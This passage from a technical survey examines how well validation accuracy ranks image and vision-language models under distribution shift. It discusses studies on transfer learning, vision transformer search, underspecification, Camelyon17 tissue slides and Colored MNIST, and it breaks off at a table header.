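Two studies from 2026 found large differences between such models at nearly equal accuracy. *Step-Level Visual Grounding Faithfulness Predicts Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Long-Horizon Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested eight models on three benchmarks and scored how well each step of a model's reasoning matched what was visible. Validation accuracy can't settle the choice between models within one percentage point of each other, but among those models, the one with the higher score had a 4 to 7% smaller drop on OOD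 data. After controlling for accuracy, the score still had a correlation of 0.68 with how much performance a model kept, though that figure is uncertain because the 24 data points come from only eight models.

*The Illusion of Grounding* (2026) tested four vision-language models on 2,000 questions. Their accuracy ranged from 92.5% to 94.2% under normal conditions, and from 41.3% to 59.9% with blurred images and misleading documents. Four models are too few to establish a trend, and this deliberate stress test is closer to added noise than to photos from a new camera or a later year. But the scores span 18.6 points under stress and only 1.7 points under normal conditions, where each score has a standard error of about 0.6 points.

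## Fine-tuned image models on 172 pairs of datasets

Developers who fine-tune an image classifier usually start from a network trained on ImageNet and may have only a few hundred pictures of their own. *Assaying Out-Of-Distribution Generalization in Transfer Learning* (Wenzel, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues, 2022) tested whether the trend line found on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet also holds for such models.

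The 172 pairs come from 36 datasets in existing benchmarks, grouped into ten tasks, each with its own set of classes. In six tasks, networks were fine-tuned on one dataset, then tested on held-out images from that dataset (ID) and on every other dataset in the task (OOD). The other four tasks come from the WILDS benchmark and have one ID and one OOD test set each.

Wenzel and colleagues fine-tuned more than 31,000 networks with nine architectures: three convolutional networks, three transformers and three simpler designs built from multilayer perceptrons. For each architecture, they varied the learning rate, the number of passes through the data and the augmentation (random changes to the training images). They trained either the whole network or only its final layer, using the full dataset, 100 images per class or 10 images per class. They ran each configuration once, so the scatter in their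 results includes variation due to the random seed.

### Four patterns

For each pair, Wenzel and colleagues plotted OOD accuracy against ID accuracy. Each plot has up to 108 points and shows only networks with all weights fine-tuned on the full dataset. The plots fall into four patterns.

In the first pattern, OOD accuracy rises with ID accuracy. An example is fine-tuning on the clip art in Office Home, a dataset of everyday objects, and testing on photographs of the same kinds of object. All the pairs in Office Home and in DomainNet, which has six styles from photographs to quick drawings, show this pattern. The curve isn't always straight, but because it rises, choosing models by ID validation accuracy works well here.

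In other plots, the points form a vertical line because the networks have nearly the same ID accuracy, in most cases close to 100%, but very different OOD accuracies. This pattern, called underspecification, occurs on Camelyon17, where networks detect tumours in tissue slides from a new hospital. It also occurs in almost every pair from SVIRO, a set of computer-rendered pictures of the back seats of ten car models, when a network fine-tuned on one car is tested on another. Choosing by validation accuracy is then close to choosing at random, and the expected regret is the gap in OOD accuracy between the best candidate and the average one.

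The remaining two patterns come from Terra Incognita, which has wildlife photographs from four camera locations. For some pairs of locations, the plot is a flat line near zero because every network fails at the new location, whatever its ID accuracy. Selection regret is small because all the candidates are bad, but a developer who keeps tuning may see validation accuracy rise and wrongly believe the model is getting better for its purpose. For the other pairs, the plot is a shapeless cloud. Some networks are clearly better than others at the new location, but validation accuracy doesn't predict which.

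Terra Incognita matches the ecologist's problem described at the start, and the result is discouraging. But in the same study, out-of-distribution accuracy clearly rises with in-distribution accuracy on iWildCam, the WILDS task with wildlife photographs from new cameras. A likely reason is that iWildCam's training photographs come from many cameras, while each Terra Incognita network was trained on photographs from only one location and could learn its background along with the animals. Wenzel and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

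Counted by task, about 45 of the 172 pairs are rising, about 91 are vertical and 12 are flat or shapeless. The other 24, from PACS and a set of four photo collections called VLCS, are either rising or vertical. These shares are weak evidence of how common each pattern is in practice, because 90 of the pairs come from SVIRO's ten cars.

The size of the accuracy drop doesn't reliably indicate how well ID accuracy ranks models for OOD performance. With a transformer called DeiT, average error on DomainNet rises from 32% ID to 70% OOD, yet the models stay in largely the same order. On SVIRO, the same architecture's error rises less, from 1.4% to 21.9%, but the plots are vertical, meaning that models with similar ID accuracy differ widely in OOD accuracy. Wenzel and colleagues found no clear relation across tasks between the strength of the correlation and the relative drop in accuracy.

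Wenzel and colleagues found that the order of the networks on OOD data was largely random from one pair of datasets to the next. They therefore reject the explanation that the vertical lines only mean the ID test is too easy to tell good networks from bad ones, because then the same networks should do best on every OOD dataset. "Largely random" is probably too strong for SVIRO. Averaged over its pairs, DeiT has an OOD error of 21.9% and DenseNet, an older convolutional network, 27.4%, with standard errors of about half a point. So there seems to be a stable difference between architectures, but noise outweighs it in any single pair.

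### Which measurements predict OOD error

A developer could also rank models by something other than accuracy. To compare the options, Wenzel and colleagues calculated Spearman's rho between each measurement and OOD error, separately for every pair of datasets. Pooling the pairs would have been misleading: if one pair is hard and another easy, the pooled points form a rising trend even when neither pair has one. They then averaged the correlations so that each task had equal weight. With $\rho_i(A,B)$ the correlation between measurement $A$ on the ID data and $B$ on the OOD data of pair $i$, and $T_t$ the set of pairs in task $t$, the score is

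$$\mathrm{score}(A,B) = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{t=1}^{10}\frac{1}{|T_t|}\sum_{i\in T_t}\rho_i(A,B).$$

The 90 SVIRO pairs therefore count for a tenth of the total, and so does the single pair of satellite datasets, FMoW.

ID classification error had the highest score of the ID measurements, an average rho of 0.49. In a single pool of models with roughly normally distributed accuracies, a rho of 0.49 would mean that about two thirds of model pairs are ranked correctly. But this average covers very different patterns, and a developer is more likely to see a correlation well above or below 0.49.

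Error on artificially corrupted ID images scored nearly as high, at 0.44. Wenzel and colleagues applied 17 kinds of corruption, such as blur and noise, at five strengths each. To test what each measurement adds to ID error, they fitted a line that predicts OOD error from ID error and correlated the measurement with what the line left unexplained, a quantity much like effective robustness. The score for corrupted images then fell to 0.01. Models that do well on clean images also tend to do well on corrupted ones (the average correlation is 0.68), and that overlap accounts for nearly all of the 0.44.

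ID log-likelihood and ID error under adversarial attack (small changes to an image designed to fool the model) predicted OOD error less well than ID accuracy did, and combining them with accuracy barely improved the prediction. ID calibration, which is how well a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy, didn't predict OOD error on average. It sometimes did on individual tasks, but the correlation was strongly positive on Terra Incognita and strongly negative on FMoW. A developer who used calibration to break ties because it had worked on one task could therefore choose worse models on another.

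A network's ImageNet accuracy before fine-tuning was among the more informative additional predictors of OOD error after controlling for ID error. Its accuracy on shifted versions of ImageNet added little beyond that. The pretrained networks lie almost perfectly on a line when their accuracy on those versions is plotted against their ImageNet accuracy, so ImageNet accuracy already contains most of the information.

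Accuracy on other OOD data predicted target error better than ID accuracy did, and it still added information after the adjustment. Wenzel and colleagues measured it for each pair by averaging a network's performance over the task's datasets other than the source and target. They call selecting networks by this average the most reliable procedure they tried. The pathology lab could apply it by keeping one of its three hospitals out of training and ranking the candidates on that hospital's slides, though this would leave less training data. The evidence comes from only six tasks, because the four WILDS tasks have no spare OOD set.

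A factor analysis, which explains the differences among the networks on all 16 measurements with a few hidden variables, supports the same conclusion. One factor contributes to error and log-likelihood on ID, corrupted and adversarial images, and also to OOD error. A separate factor contributes to nearly all the OOD measurements and to none of the others. If part of OOD performance varies independently of everything measurable on source data, no combination of source measurements can fully predict how the networks rank OOD.

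### The advice to maximize ID accuracy

Wenzel and colleagues never saw OOD accuracy fall systematically as ID accuracy rose. They conclude that maximizing ID accuracy is still a good strategy for improving OOD accuracy, and they advise against shrinking a network in the hope that it will generalize better. However, Teney and colleagues (2023) later found that OOD accuracy did fall as ID accuracy rose on the Camelyon17 hospital slides, which both studies used.

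For the pools that Wenzel and colleagues tested, the advice follows from the four patterns. It helps where the line rises and does no harm on average in the other cases. But a falling trend is hard to see in these pools because they mix nine architectures with good and bad settings. Wenzel and colleagues note that the outlying points in their plots are mostly networks that never converged. Those networks do badly both in and out of distribution, which pulls the overall trend upwards. A developer will already have discarded them and will be choosing among the networks in the dense region of the plot, where the order could be quite different.

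The effects of individual settings mostly support the advice. Augmentation raised ID accuracy on average and tended to raise OOD accuracy more, especially with few training images, so selecting on validation accuracy would usually lead to using augmentation, though the ID gain would understate the OOD gain. Results were more mixed with only ten images per class, where training just the final layer beat training the whole network on 40% of the tasks. Its advantage was more noticeable on OOD data, so validation accuracy may understate its value when data are scarce.

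### Nine architectures, task by task

Wenzel and colleagues also report average errors for each architecture on each task, with hyperparameters chosen on ID validation data. The table gives Spearman's rho between the nine ID averages and the nine OOD averages. It also gives the regret, in percentage points, from choosing the architecture with the lowest average ID error.

| Task | Shift | Pairs | Pattern | Rho | Regret |
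|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RxRx1 | New batches of cell images | 1 | Rising | 1.00 | 0 |
| FMoW | Later satellite images | 1 | Rising | 0.98 | 0 |
| Office Home | Style | 12 | Rising | 0.97 | 0 |
| DomainNet | Style | 30 | Rising | 0.83 | 0 |
| iWildCam | New cameras | 1 | Rising | 0.68 | 0.7 |
| VLCS | Other photo collections | 12 | Rising or vertical | 0.73 | 0.3 |
| PACS | Style | 12 | Rising or vertical | 0.33 | 0 |
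| SVIRO | Other cars | 90 | Mostly vertical | 0.85 | 0.1 |
| Camelyon17 | New hospital | 1 | Vertical | 0.82 | 1.9 |
| Terra Incognita | Other camera location | 12 | Flat or shapeless | 0.75 | 1.8 |

Most of these correlations are far above 0.49, even where the individual plots show no clear trend. Averaging removes much of the noise from single runs and single pairs of datasets and leaves a fairly consistent order of architectures. DeiT or Swin, both transformers, has the lowest average ID error on every task, and one of the two has the lowest OOD error on every task except VLCS. On every task, the architecture with the lowest average ID error has an average OOD error less than 2 points above that of the best architecture. This gap is largest on Camelyon17, but the averages there have standard errors of 2 to 4 points, so it may be noise.

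PACS has by far the lowest correlation, but its regret is zero because DeiT ranks first on both ID and OOD error. The two rankings differ further down, where the three convolutional networks are third to fifth on ID error but among the worst four OOD. ResNet50 has a lower ID error than the standard vision transformer (5.4% against 6.3%) but a higher OOD error (49.9% against 41.5%). A developer choosing between those two by validation accuracy would end up with an OOD error more than 8 points higher.

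Wenzel and colleagues warn that these architectures also differ in pretraining method, and sometimes in pretraining data, so the results can't show the effect of architecture alone.

### Three thousand vision transformers

*Vision Transformer Neural Architecture Search for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Ho, Vo and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to varying the architecture alone. A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and represents each patch by a list of numbers. Designers can vary the length of that list (the embedding dimension), the number of layers and the internal size of each layer. Training thousands of such networks separately would take a great deal of computation, so Ho and colleagues drew 1,000 architectures at random from each of three existing "supernets" (Tiny, Small and Base), large networks that contain many smaller ones. Every architecture inherited its weights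 from its supernet. This removes most differences in training, though an architecture might rank differently if trained by itself.

Ho and colleagues tested all 3,000 models on ImageNet and eight shifted datasets, and used Kendall's tau to measure how well ID accuracy agreed with accuracy on each shifted dataset. Agreement was highest for ImageNet-P, whose images are only slightly altered, for example by small changes in brightness or rotation. They describe the correlations as relatively low on the other seven datasets, where the shift is stronger. Those datasets include sketches, artistic renditions, heavily corrupted images, images from a generative model, and photographs chosen because they fool classifiers.

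For comparison, they calculated tau for measurements that need no trained model, including the number of parameters. The values below are averages over the three supernets.

| Test set | Content | Tau with number of parameters |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | Original validation images (ID) | 0.46 |
| ImageNet-A | Photographs chosen to fool classifiers | 0.59 |
| ImageNet-R | Artistic renditions | 0.48 |
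| ImageNet-P | Slight alterations | 0.45 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | Black-and-white sketches | 0.43 |
| Stylized ImageNet | Photographs with altered textures | 0.39 |
| ImageNet-O | Unfamiliar objects, scored on detecting them | 0.36 |
| ImageNet-C | Corruptions such as blur and noise | 0.27 |
| ImageNet-D | Hard images from a generative model | −0.08 |

The number of parameters ranks these architectures about as well on sketches and renditions as on ImageNet itself, but hardly at all on ImageNet-D. Except on ImageNet-A and ImageNet-D, its tau varies a lot between supernets, with standard deviations of 0.25 to 0.42. Averaged over the eight shifted datasets, its tau is 0.36, higher than that of any specialized formula devised to predict a network's accuracy without training it.

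Ho and colleagues then looked at the architectures a developer would pick. They divided the Small architectures into 30 size ranges and selected the one with the highest ImageNet accuracy in each. The selected architectures generally did worse on the shifted data than other available architectures, and in some plots the selected architectures with higher ID accuracy had lower OOD accuracy.

### How much a narrow range explains

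The 1,000 architectures from each supernet have very similar ID accuracy, and this narrow range lowers any correlation, as it did for the diabetic adults. ID accuracy spans 1.06 points in Tiny, 2.25 in Small and 0.56 in Base. The average span on the shifted data is 3.81, 4.86 and 2.74 points, respectively.

Suppose OOD accuracy rises by 1.5 points for each point of ID accuracy. If we use the spans in place of standard deviations, the correlation $r$ would be 1.5 × 1.06/3.81 = 0.42 in Tiny, 0.69 in Small and 0.31 in Base. If accuracies are normally distributed, these correspond to a tau of about 0.27, 0.49 and 0.20. A positive trend could therefore produce low values of tau here, so these values don't contradict the strong trends in pools where ID accuracy runs from 50% to 90%.

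Sampling error makes the problem worse. If two architectures with similar accuracy differ in correctness on 5% of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, the difference between their scores has a standard error of 0.1 points. That is about the typical gap between two random architectures in Base, so part of the ID order there is probably due to chance.

But a narrow ID range doesn't explain why OOD accuracy varies so much. On ImageNet-D, it spans 9.79 points in Tiny, 9.65 in Small and 7.99 in Base. If ID accuracy explained all of this, each point of it would have to add about 9 points of OOD accuracy in Tiny, 4 in Small and 14 in Base, which isn't plausible for one underlying relation. Sampling error again accounts for some of the spread. ImageNet-D has only about 4,800 images, and 1,000 equally good models with an accuracy near 14% and independent errors would span about 3 points by chance.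 Most of the rest must come from properties that ID accuracy barely reflects.

Ho and colleagues identify embedding dimension as one such property. In the Small supernet, OOD accuracies form two clusters. Most architectures with an embedding dimension of 320 are in the lower cluster, and those with 384 or 448 tend to be in the higher one. With the other design choices held roughly fixed, embedding dimension had an overall tau of 0.65 with OOD accuracy. They suggest that wider networks learn more of the fine detail in images, and found that these networks did better on test images filtered to keep such detail.

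They also trained a few standard transformers separately on 100 ImageNet classes. Widening one from 768 to 840 raised its accuracy on renditions from 41.6% to 48.3%, while adding four layers lowered it to 37.8%. Single runs are weak evidence, but when two architectures are a few tenths of a point apart on validation data, the wider one seems likely to do better on this family of shifts.

### Ranking pretrained backbones

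Developers choose among pretrained networks, or backbones, more often than among points in a design space. *Self-supervised Benchmark Lottery on ImageNet* (2025) compared backbones trained on images without labels. Their ImageNet accuracy correlated at 0.99 with their accuracy on ImageNet-V2 and on a relabelled version of the original images, and their ranks changed little. The correlation was about 0.6 on renditions, sketches, and photographs chosen to fool classifiers. If the models' accuracies were normally distributed, ImageNet accuracy would put about 70% of model pairs in the right order at that correlation.

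Models' ranking on source data can predict their ranking well on one target dataset and poorly on another. Hanson and Jha (2026), in *Benchmarking the Domain Gap*, studied capsule endoscopy, in which a patient swallows a small camera that films the gut and a classifier sorts the frames into classes such as ulcer, bleeding or normal. They fine-tuned 11 backbones on images from a Norwegian hospital with the same training recipe, then measured each model's macro F1 on held-out Norwegian videos and on two other datasets, using only the eight classes that all three share. Spearman's rho between the Norwegian ranking and the target ranking was 0.70 for Galar, a dataset from two German clinics, and 0.19 for a test set from a hospital in Delhi. The Swin-B backbone ranked first on the Norwegian and German images but fifth on those from Delhi.

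With 11 models, both correlations are very uncertain. Their approximate 95% intervals are 0.2 to 0.9 for the German target and −0.5 to 0.7 for the Delhi target, so performance on the two targets could be equally predictable. However, Hanson and Jha report the same kind of instability among 11 further configurations trained on a different dataset. They also point out that doctors at different sites may differ in how they distinguish erosions from ulcers, for example, so a change in rank can reflect differences in the labels as well as the images.

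The German and Delhi rankings agreed only weakly, so a ranking from the German clinics would have been a poor way to choose a model for Delhi. Weak agreement between targets also limits how well any single selection rule can work for both. Spearman's rho is an ordinary correlation between ranks. If two targets' rankings are unrelated, the squares of a third ranking's correlations with them can't add up to more than 1, so no single score can have a rho above 0.71 with both. The same limit applies to selecting models on held-out OOD data, as Wenzel and colleagues recommend.

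## Tumour detection in tissue slides from a new hospital

The Camelyon17-WILDS dataset closely matches the problem of the pathology lab that trains on slides from three hospitals and sells its model to a fourth. *WILDS* (2020) introduced it as one of ten benchmark tasks with realistic distribution shifts. Each image is a 96-by-96-pixel patch from a scan of lymph node tissue, and the model predicts whether the patch contains tumour. The tissue comes from patients whose breast cancer may have spread. Three hospitals supply the training and ID validation patches, a fourth supplies an OOD validation set, and a fifth supplies the OOD test set. Half the patches contain tumour, so guessing gives 50% accuracy.

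Laboratories stain tissue to make its structure visible, and earlier work on similar datasets suggests that staining is the main difference between slides from different hospitals. A model trained on slides from three hospitals could learn to ignore colour because it varies between them, but standard training doesn't require this.

In *WILDS*, the convolutional network DenseNet-121 averaged 93.2% on ID data and 70.3% at the test hospital. *Transfer Calibrated Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) repeated the training and got 96.6% on ID validation, and 78.7% and 67.3% at the two unseen hospitals. These figures describe a single architecture, so they show how far accuracy falls but not whether models' ranking changes. Among researchers who compared many models, Miller and colleagues found a loose scatter, Wenzel and colleagues found a vertical line, and Teney, Lin and colleagues, in *ID and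 OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (2023), found a trend that rises and then falls.

### A wide scatter at 95% ID accuracy

Miller and colleagues trained a range of neural networks and simpler random-feature models on Camelyon17 from scratch, with many random seeds. Models with 95% ID accuracy had OOD accuracies from about 50%, which is no better than guessing, to 95%. A developer choosing among them by validation accuracy could therefore pick a model that fails at the new hospital. The $R^2$ of the fitted line was 0.40, compared with 0.98 for the satellite images.

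Random variation between training runs doesn't explain most of this scatter. When Miller and colleagues trained each model ten times and averaged its accuracies, $R^2$ was 0.39. If run-to-run noise in OOD accuracy had caused all the scatter, averaging ten runs would have cut the noise variance to a tenth and raised $R^2$ to about 0.87. So most of the scatter must come from something that stays the same across runs, such as a difference between architectures.

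It could also come from the test set. The test hospital's roughly 85,000 patches come from only ten slides, and patches from one slide share the same tissue and staining. For a model with 80% accuracy, the standard error would be 0.14 points if all patches were independent, and about 13 points if the model classified each slide's patches either all correctly or all incorrectly. The true standard error is somewhere in between. Averaging over runs doesn't reduce this error, because every run is tested on the same ten slides.

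Miller and colleagues tested the effect of such repetition using CIFAR-10 pictures of airplanes and cats. They drew a few images per class and filled a 10,000-image test set with altered copies. With one or two original images per class, the line fitted very badly. As the number of originals rose to 100 or more, $R^2$ increased from 0.66 to 0.94. Repetition in the training set mattered much less, with $R^2$ still at 0.89 when there were two original training images per class. The small number of test slides is therefore a plausible cause of the scatter on Camelyon17, though the simulation can't show how much of the scatter it explains.

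The next table gives $R^2$ for different ways of training on Camelyon17.

| Training | $R^2$, single runs | $R^2$, averages of ten runs |
|---|---|---|
| From scratch, to convergence | 0.40 | 0.39 |
| Stopped at the best ID validation accuracy | not reported | 0.77 |
| Stopped at the best accuracy on the OOD validation hospital | not reported | 0.46 |
| Pretrained on ImageNet | 0.05 | 0.14 |
| With colour jitter | 0.77 | 0.95 |

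Among models pretrained on ImageNet, ID accuracy had almost no relation to OOD accuracy, unlike on the wildlife photographs. Pretraining therefore does not guarantee that validation accuracy will rank models well.

Colour jitter randomly changes the colours of training patches to imitate the differences between hospitals. It raised average OOD accuracy considerably and made the ranking much more reliable, with $R^2$ rising from 0.40 to 0.77. If the transformed accuracies were jointly normal, validation accuracy would order about 72% of model pairs correctly at the lower value and 84% at the higher one. With jitter, averaging over runs also helps, unlike before. If run-to-run noise were the only source of scatter, averaging would raise $R^2$ from 0.77 to 0.97, close to the 0.95 that Miller and colleagues found.

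The likely explanation is that models trained without jitter differ in how much they rely on stain colour, while jitter makes colour a poor cue for every model trained with it. A pathology lab can use jitter without any slides from its customer, since it knows that staining will differ. However, all the models trained with jitter had fairly high ID accuracy, and Miller and colleagues don't know whether weaker models would follow the same line.

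The effect of early stopping is harder to explain, and Miller and colleagues don't explain it. The effect is encouraging for developers, who often keep the version of a model with the best validation score. But the 0.77 is for averages of ten runs, and a developer normally releases a model from a single run.

### Underspecification

Section by section, the vertical line and the loose scatter raise the same puzzle: how can models be equally good on source data and so unequal elsewhere? D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training pipeline underspecified if it can return many models with about equally good held-out performance on the source domain. Let the risk of a model $f$ on the source distribution $P$ be

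$$R_P(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(X,Y)\sim P}\left[\ell(f(X),Y)\right],$$

and let $\mathcal{F}^*$ be the set of models whose risk is close to the lowest the pipeline can reach. Validation accuracy can tell a developer that a model belongs to $\mathcal{F}^*$, but not which member of $\mathcal{F}^*$ is best on other data. That can depend on arbitrary choices such as the random seed.

D'Amour and colleagues illustrate this with a standard epidemic model that has two unknowns, the transmission rate $\beta$ and the average number of days $D$ that a person stays infectious. Early on, infections grow at the rate $\beta - 1/D$, so early case counts can be used to estimate only that difference. Setting $\beta = 0.3$ and $D = 10$ gives a growth rate of 0.2, as does setting $\beta = 0.7$ and $D = 2$, so both pairs fit the early data equally well. But at the peak of the epidemic, about 30% of the population is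 infected at once in the first case and under 5% in the second.

D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet that differed only in their random seed. Their accuracy averaged 75.9% on ordinary test images, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points, and 19.7% on heavily pixelated images, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. Accuracy on ordinary images correlated only weakly with accuracy on each kind of corrupted image, and the 95% confidence interval for each correlation included zero.

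They also built 1,000 genetic models that predict pressure inside the eye. The models differed in which genetic variant they used from each cluster of closely correlated ones, a choice that hardly affects ID performance. Spearman's rho between the models' performance on British participants, who supplied the training data, and on participants from other backgrounds was 0.135. With that correlation, ID performance orders about 55% of pairs of models correctly, compared with 50% by chance.

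In a medical imaging example closer to the tissue slides, ten models for detecting diabetic eye disease differed only in the random seed used for fine-tuning. Their performance varied more on images from a type of camera absent from the training data than on the standard test set. There were only 287 images from the new camera, compared with 3,712 in the standard test set, but the difference in variation still had a p-value of 0.007 in a test that accounted for the smaller sample.

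Underspecification differs from a conflict between ID and OOD accuracy. D'Amour and colleagues illustrate such a conflict with skin photographs in which doctors had drawn surgical ink around suspicious lesions. The ink helps predict the diagnosis, so the most accurate model on that data has to use it and will do worse where there is no ink. All well-trained models would share this defect. With underspecification, by contrast, $\mathcal{F}^*$ may contain a model that does well on both source and target. Choosing that model wouldn't require giving up any ID accuracy, but the developer has no way to identify it.

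In *WILDS*, the standard deviation between runs averaged 2.6 points OOD and 2.0 points ID, leaving out two datasets scored on small subgroups. This small difference is some reason to doubt that underspecification is a large problem across its tasks. On Camelyon17, the standard deviations were 6.4 points OOD and 5.2 points ID. But *WILDS* stopped training according to accuracy on the OOD validation hospital, so different runs would have stopped at different stages, which probably explains why ID accuracy varied so much. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about models with equal ID accuracy.

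### Retraining the last layer

Teney and colleagues suspected that Camelyon17 also involves a real conflict between ID and OOD accuracy, where different models score highest on each. They call this misspecification.

They started with ten DenseNet-121 networks that the dataset's creators had already trained with different seeds. They froze every layer except the last, so each network turned a patch into a fixed list of features and only the weights on those features could change. They then retrained the last layer of each network from a random start, using ten new seeds and between one and ten epochs (passes through the training data). This gave 1,000 models (10 networks × 10 seeds × 10 training lengths), all trained with standard ERM.

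To cover a wider range of behaviour, they trained another set of last layers in groups of 24, with a penalty on classifiers that resemble each other. If $f$ is the frozen network, $h = f(x)$ the features of patch $x$, and $g_i$ the $i$-th of $n$ classifiers, the loss is

$$L = L_{\mathrm{class}} + \lambda \sum_{x}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=i+1}^{n} \nabla_h g_i(h)\cdot\nabla_h g_j(h).$$

$L_{\mathrm{class}}$ is the ordinary classification loss, and $\nabla_h g_i(h)$ is the gradient of a classifier's largest output with respect to the features, which measures how sensitive that output is to each feature. Because these classifiers are linear, the gradient is the weights for the predicted class. If two classifiers predict the same class from similar weights, their gradients have a large dot product, so training pushes them towards different features. Teney and colleagues chose $n = 24$ and $\lambda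 = 10$ because these values produced a wide range of ID accuracies. Repeating the procedure for every network, seed and training length gave 24,000 models.

Each plot covers one pretrained network. Among the ERM models, the retraining seed made little difference, but in nearly all ten plots, OOD accuracy tended to fall as ID accuracy rose across training lengths. The models trained with the penalty extended this pattern. In the clearer plots, OOD accuracy first rose with ID accuracy and then fell as ID accuracy kept improving, so the model with the highest validation accuracy did not have the highest OOD accuracy.

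A simple case of the linear model in Teney and colleagues' appendix produces the same shape. Suppose a reliable feature $x$ predicts a numerical outcome $y$ with an error of variance 1 in every domain. An unstable feature $z$ equals $y$ plus independent noise, whose variance $v$ is 1 in the source and 9 in the target. In tissue, $x$ might stand for the shape of the cells and $z$ for a property of the stain. If a model predicts $x + w(z - x)$, where $w$ is its weight on the unstable feature, its mean squared error is

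$$(1-w)^2 + w^2 v.$$

| Weight $w$ on the unstable feature | ID error | OOD error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.82 | 0.90 |
| 0.3 | 0.58 | 1.30 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 2.50 |

Error on source data is lowest at a weight of 0.5, so training moves the model towards that value. Until the weight reaches 0.1, the model improves on both source and target, because giving even a noisy feature a little weight helps. Beyond that, each further gain on the source lowers accuracy on the target. Teney and colleagues prove a related result for linear regression, that adding a spurious feature lowers the loss on source data and raises it on target data if the feature's noise changes enough between the two. In this example, this requires the noise variance in the target to be above 3.

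### How a falling trend turns into a vertical line

Wenzel and colleagues had seen only a vertical line on Camelyon17. To show how that could happen, Teney and colleagues plotted only the ERM models trained for ten epochs, with all ten pretrained networks in one plot. These 100 models formed a vertical line.

An invented example with two pretrained networks shows why. After one, five and ten epochs, both have ID accuracies of 96.5%, 97% and 97.5%. The OOD accuracies are 81.5%, 81% and 80.5% for network A, and 88.5%, 88% and 87.5% for network B. Within each network, the correlation between ID and OOD accuracy is −1. Across all six models it shrinks to −0.12, because the 7-point gap between the networks is much larger than the 1-point fall within each. If only the ten-epoch models are plotted, no trend is visible because both have an ID accuracy of 97.5%.

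Teney and colleagues argue that earlier studies missed falling trends because they sampled too narrow a set of models. They say that comparing many architectures doesn't necessarily help, since different architectures often learn similar features. They also object to studies that tune every method for ID accuracy before comparing ID and OOD accuracy. One benchmark's developers did this, got ID accuracies of 98 to 99% for every method, and reported no correlation, but a correlation would have been very hard to detect with so little variation in ID accuracy.

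### How far the sampling argument reaches

The argument is convincing for Camelyon17, because Teney and colleagues produced both patterns from the same models. It doesn't carry over to every dataset. Miller and colleagues varied training length on CIFAR-10 and the satellite images, but their networks stayed on the rising line, so those datasets presumably have no falling trend.

The fall among ordinary models is also small. For each pretrained network, Teney and colleagues' close-up plots of the ERM models cover only about 2 points of ID accuracy and 2 points of accuracy on the OOD validation hospital. Pretrained networks differ more from one another. Models built on one network scored roughly 79 to 81% at that hospital and models built on another scored 87 to 89%, though both groups had ID accuracies of about 96 to 98%. A developer might lose a point or two by training the last layer for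 the wrong number of epochs, but could lose eight by choosing the wrong pretrained network. That larger loss comes from underspecification, and giving up ID accuracy wouldn't avoid it.

The clearest falls appear among the models trained with the diversity penalty. Few developers would have such models in their candidate pool, because an ordinary search varies the learning rate, weight decay or architecture and doesn't train 24 classifiers to rely on different features. These models do show that the same frozen features can support one classifier with lower ID accuracy but higher OOD accuracy than another. Teney and colleagues' experiment doesn't show whether a typical hyperparameter search would include such a classifier.

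A developer who knew that target accuracy falls at the highest validation accuracies would still need to find where the fall begins. A model deliberately chosen for its lower validation accuracy could just as well be on the rising part of the curve, where it would be worse on both source and target. Labelled slides from another hospital would help more. *WILDS* found that, for its baseline models, selecting on an OOD validation set gave OOD performance as good as or better than selecting on ID validation.

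No one knows how often OOD accuracy falls as ID accuracy rises, and Teney and colleagues say this is difficult to estimate. They found inverse correlations in four of five further datasets, including Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs with altered backgrounds. Some of these correlations are mild. On school yearbook portraits from different periods, OOD accuracy mostly rose with ID accuracy and fell slightly only among the most accurate models. Teney and colleagues consider this decline important because the best models are compared in that range, and developers usually choose their final model from it.

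They also suggest, informally, that the pattern depends on how severe the shift is. Mild shifts would give a rising line, stronger ones a vertical or falling line, and extreme ones a flat line near the bottom. Developers would have to judge severity beforehand to use this, and the drop in accuracy is a poor guide to it, as Wenzel and colleagues' results on DomainNet and SVIRO showed. The number of misleading features a model can use probably matters more, but developers may not be able to determine it from source data alone.

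### Current pathology models

Many pathology developers now start from foundation models, large networks that have learned general features from huge numbers of tissue images. *A Distributional Robustness Margin For Pathology Foundation Models* (2026) compared 20 of them on Camelyon data by predicting a patch's tissue class or hospital from the patches closest to it in each model's feature space. With UNI, balanced accuracy was 98.2% for tissue class and 99.9% for hospital. With GenBio-PathFM, the figures were 98.3% and 92.7%.

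UNI and GenBio-PathFM are practically tied on tissue class, but UNI scored 0.11 on the robustness index and GenBio-PathFM scored 0.84. The index measures how far biological features outweigh the hospital's signature among neighbouring patches. A classifier built on UNI's features may therefore have more opportunity to rely on staining, even if its validation accuracy is the same. This is a reason to distrust a tie in validation accuracy, although the index doesn't measure accuracy at an unseen hospital.

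Researchers are also trying to remove hospital-specific signals from existing models. *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026) did this with ten foundation models, and *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) pursued the same goal. If such fine-tuning reduces the usefulness of staining as a cue as much as colour jitter did, validation accuracy should also rank the resulting classifiers more reliably. To test this, researchers would need to plot ID against OOD accuracy for many classifiers built on these models, as Miller and colleagues did for networks trained from scratch.

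## Colored MNIST, where the ranking reverses by construction

With the tissue slides, nobody knows how much each model relies on staining. Colored MNIST is an artificial dataset whose designers set exactly how well each feature predicts the label, so we can work out how validation accuracy will rank the models before training any of them.

Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues made Colored MNIST for *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019) from MNIST, a collection of greyscale handwritten digits. They gave each image a preliminary label, 0 for the digits 0 to 4 and 1 for the digits 5 to 9, and then flipped each label with 25% probability. Finally, they coloured each digit to match its new label, red for 1 and green for 0, but swapped the colours in 10% of the images in one training domain, 20% in the other and 90% in the test domain.

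The digits were coloured after the label noise was added, so colour depends on the noisy label and shape does not. The table gives the accuracy, in percent, of a model that reads one of the two features perfectly and ignores the other.

| Feature used | Training domain 1 | Training domain 2 | Both together (ID) | Test domain (OOD) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
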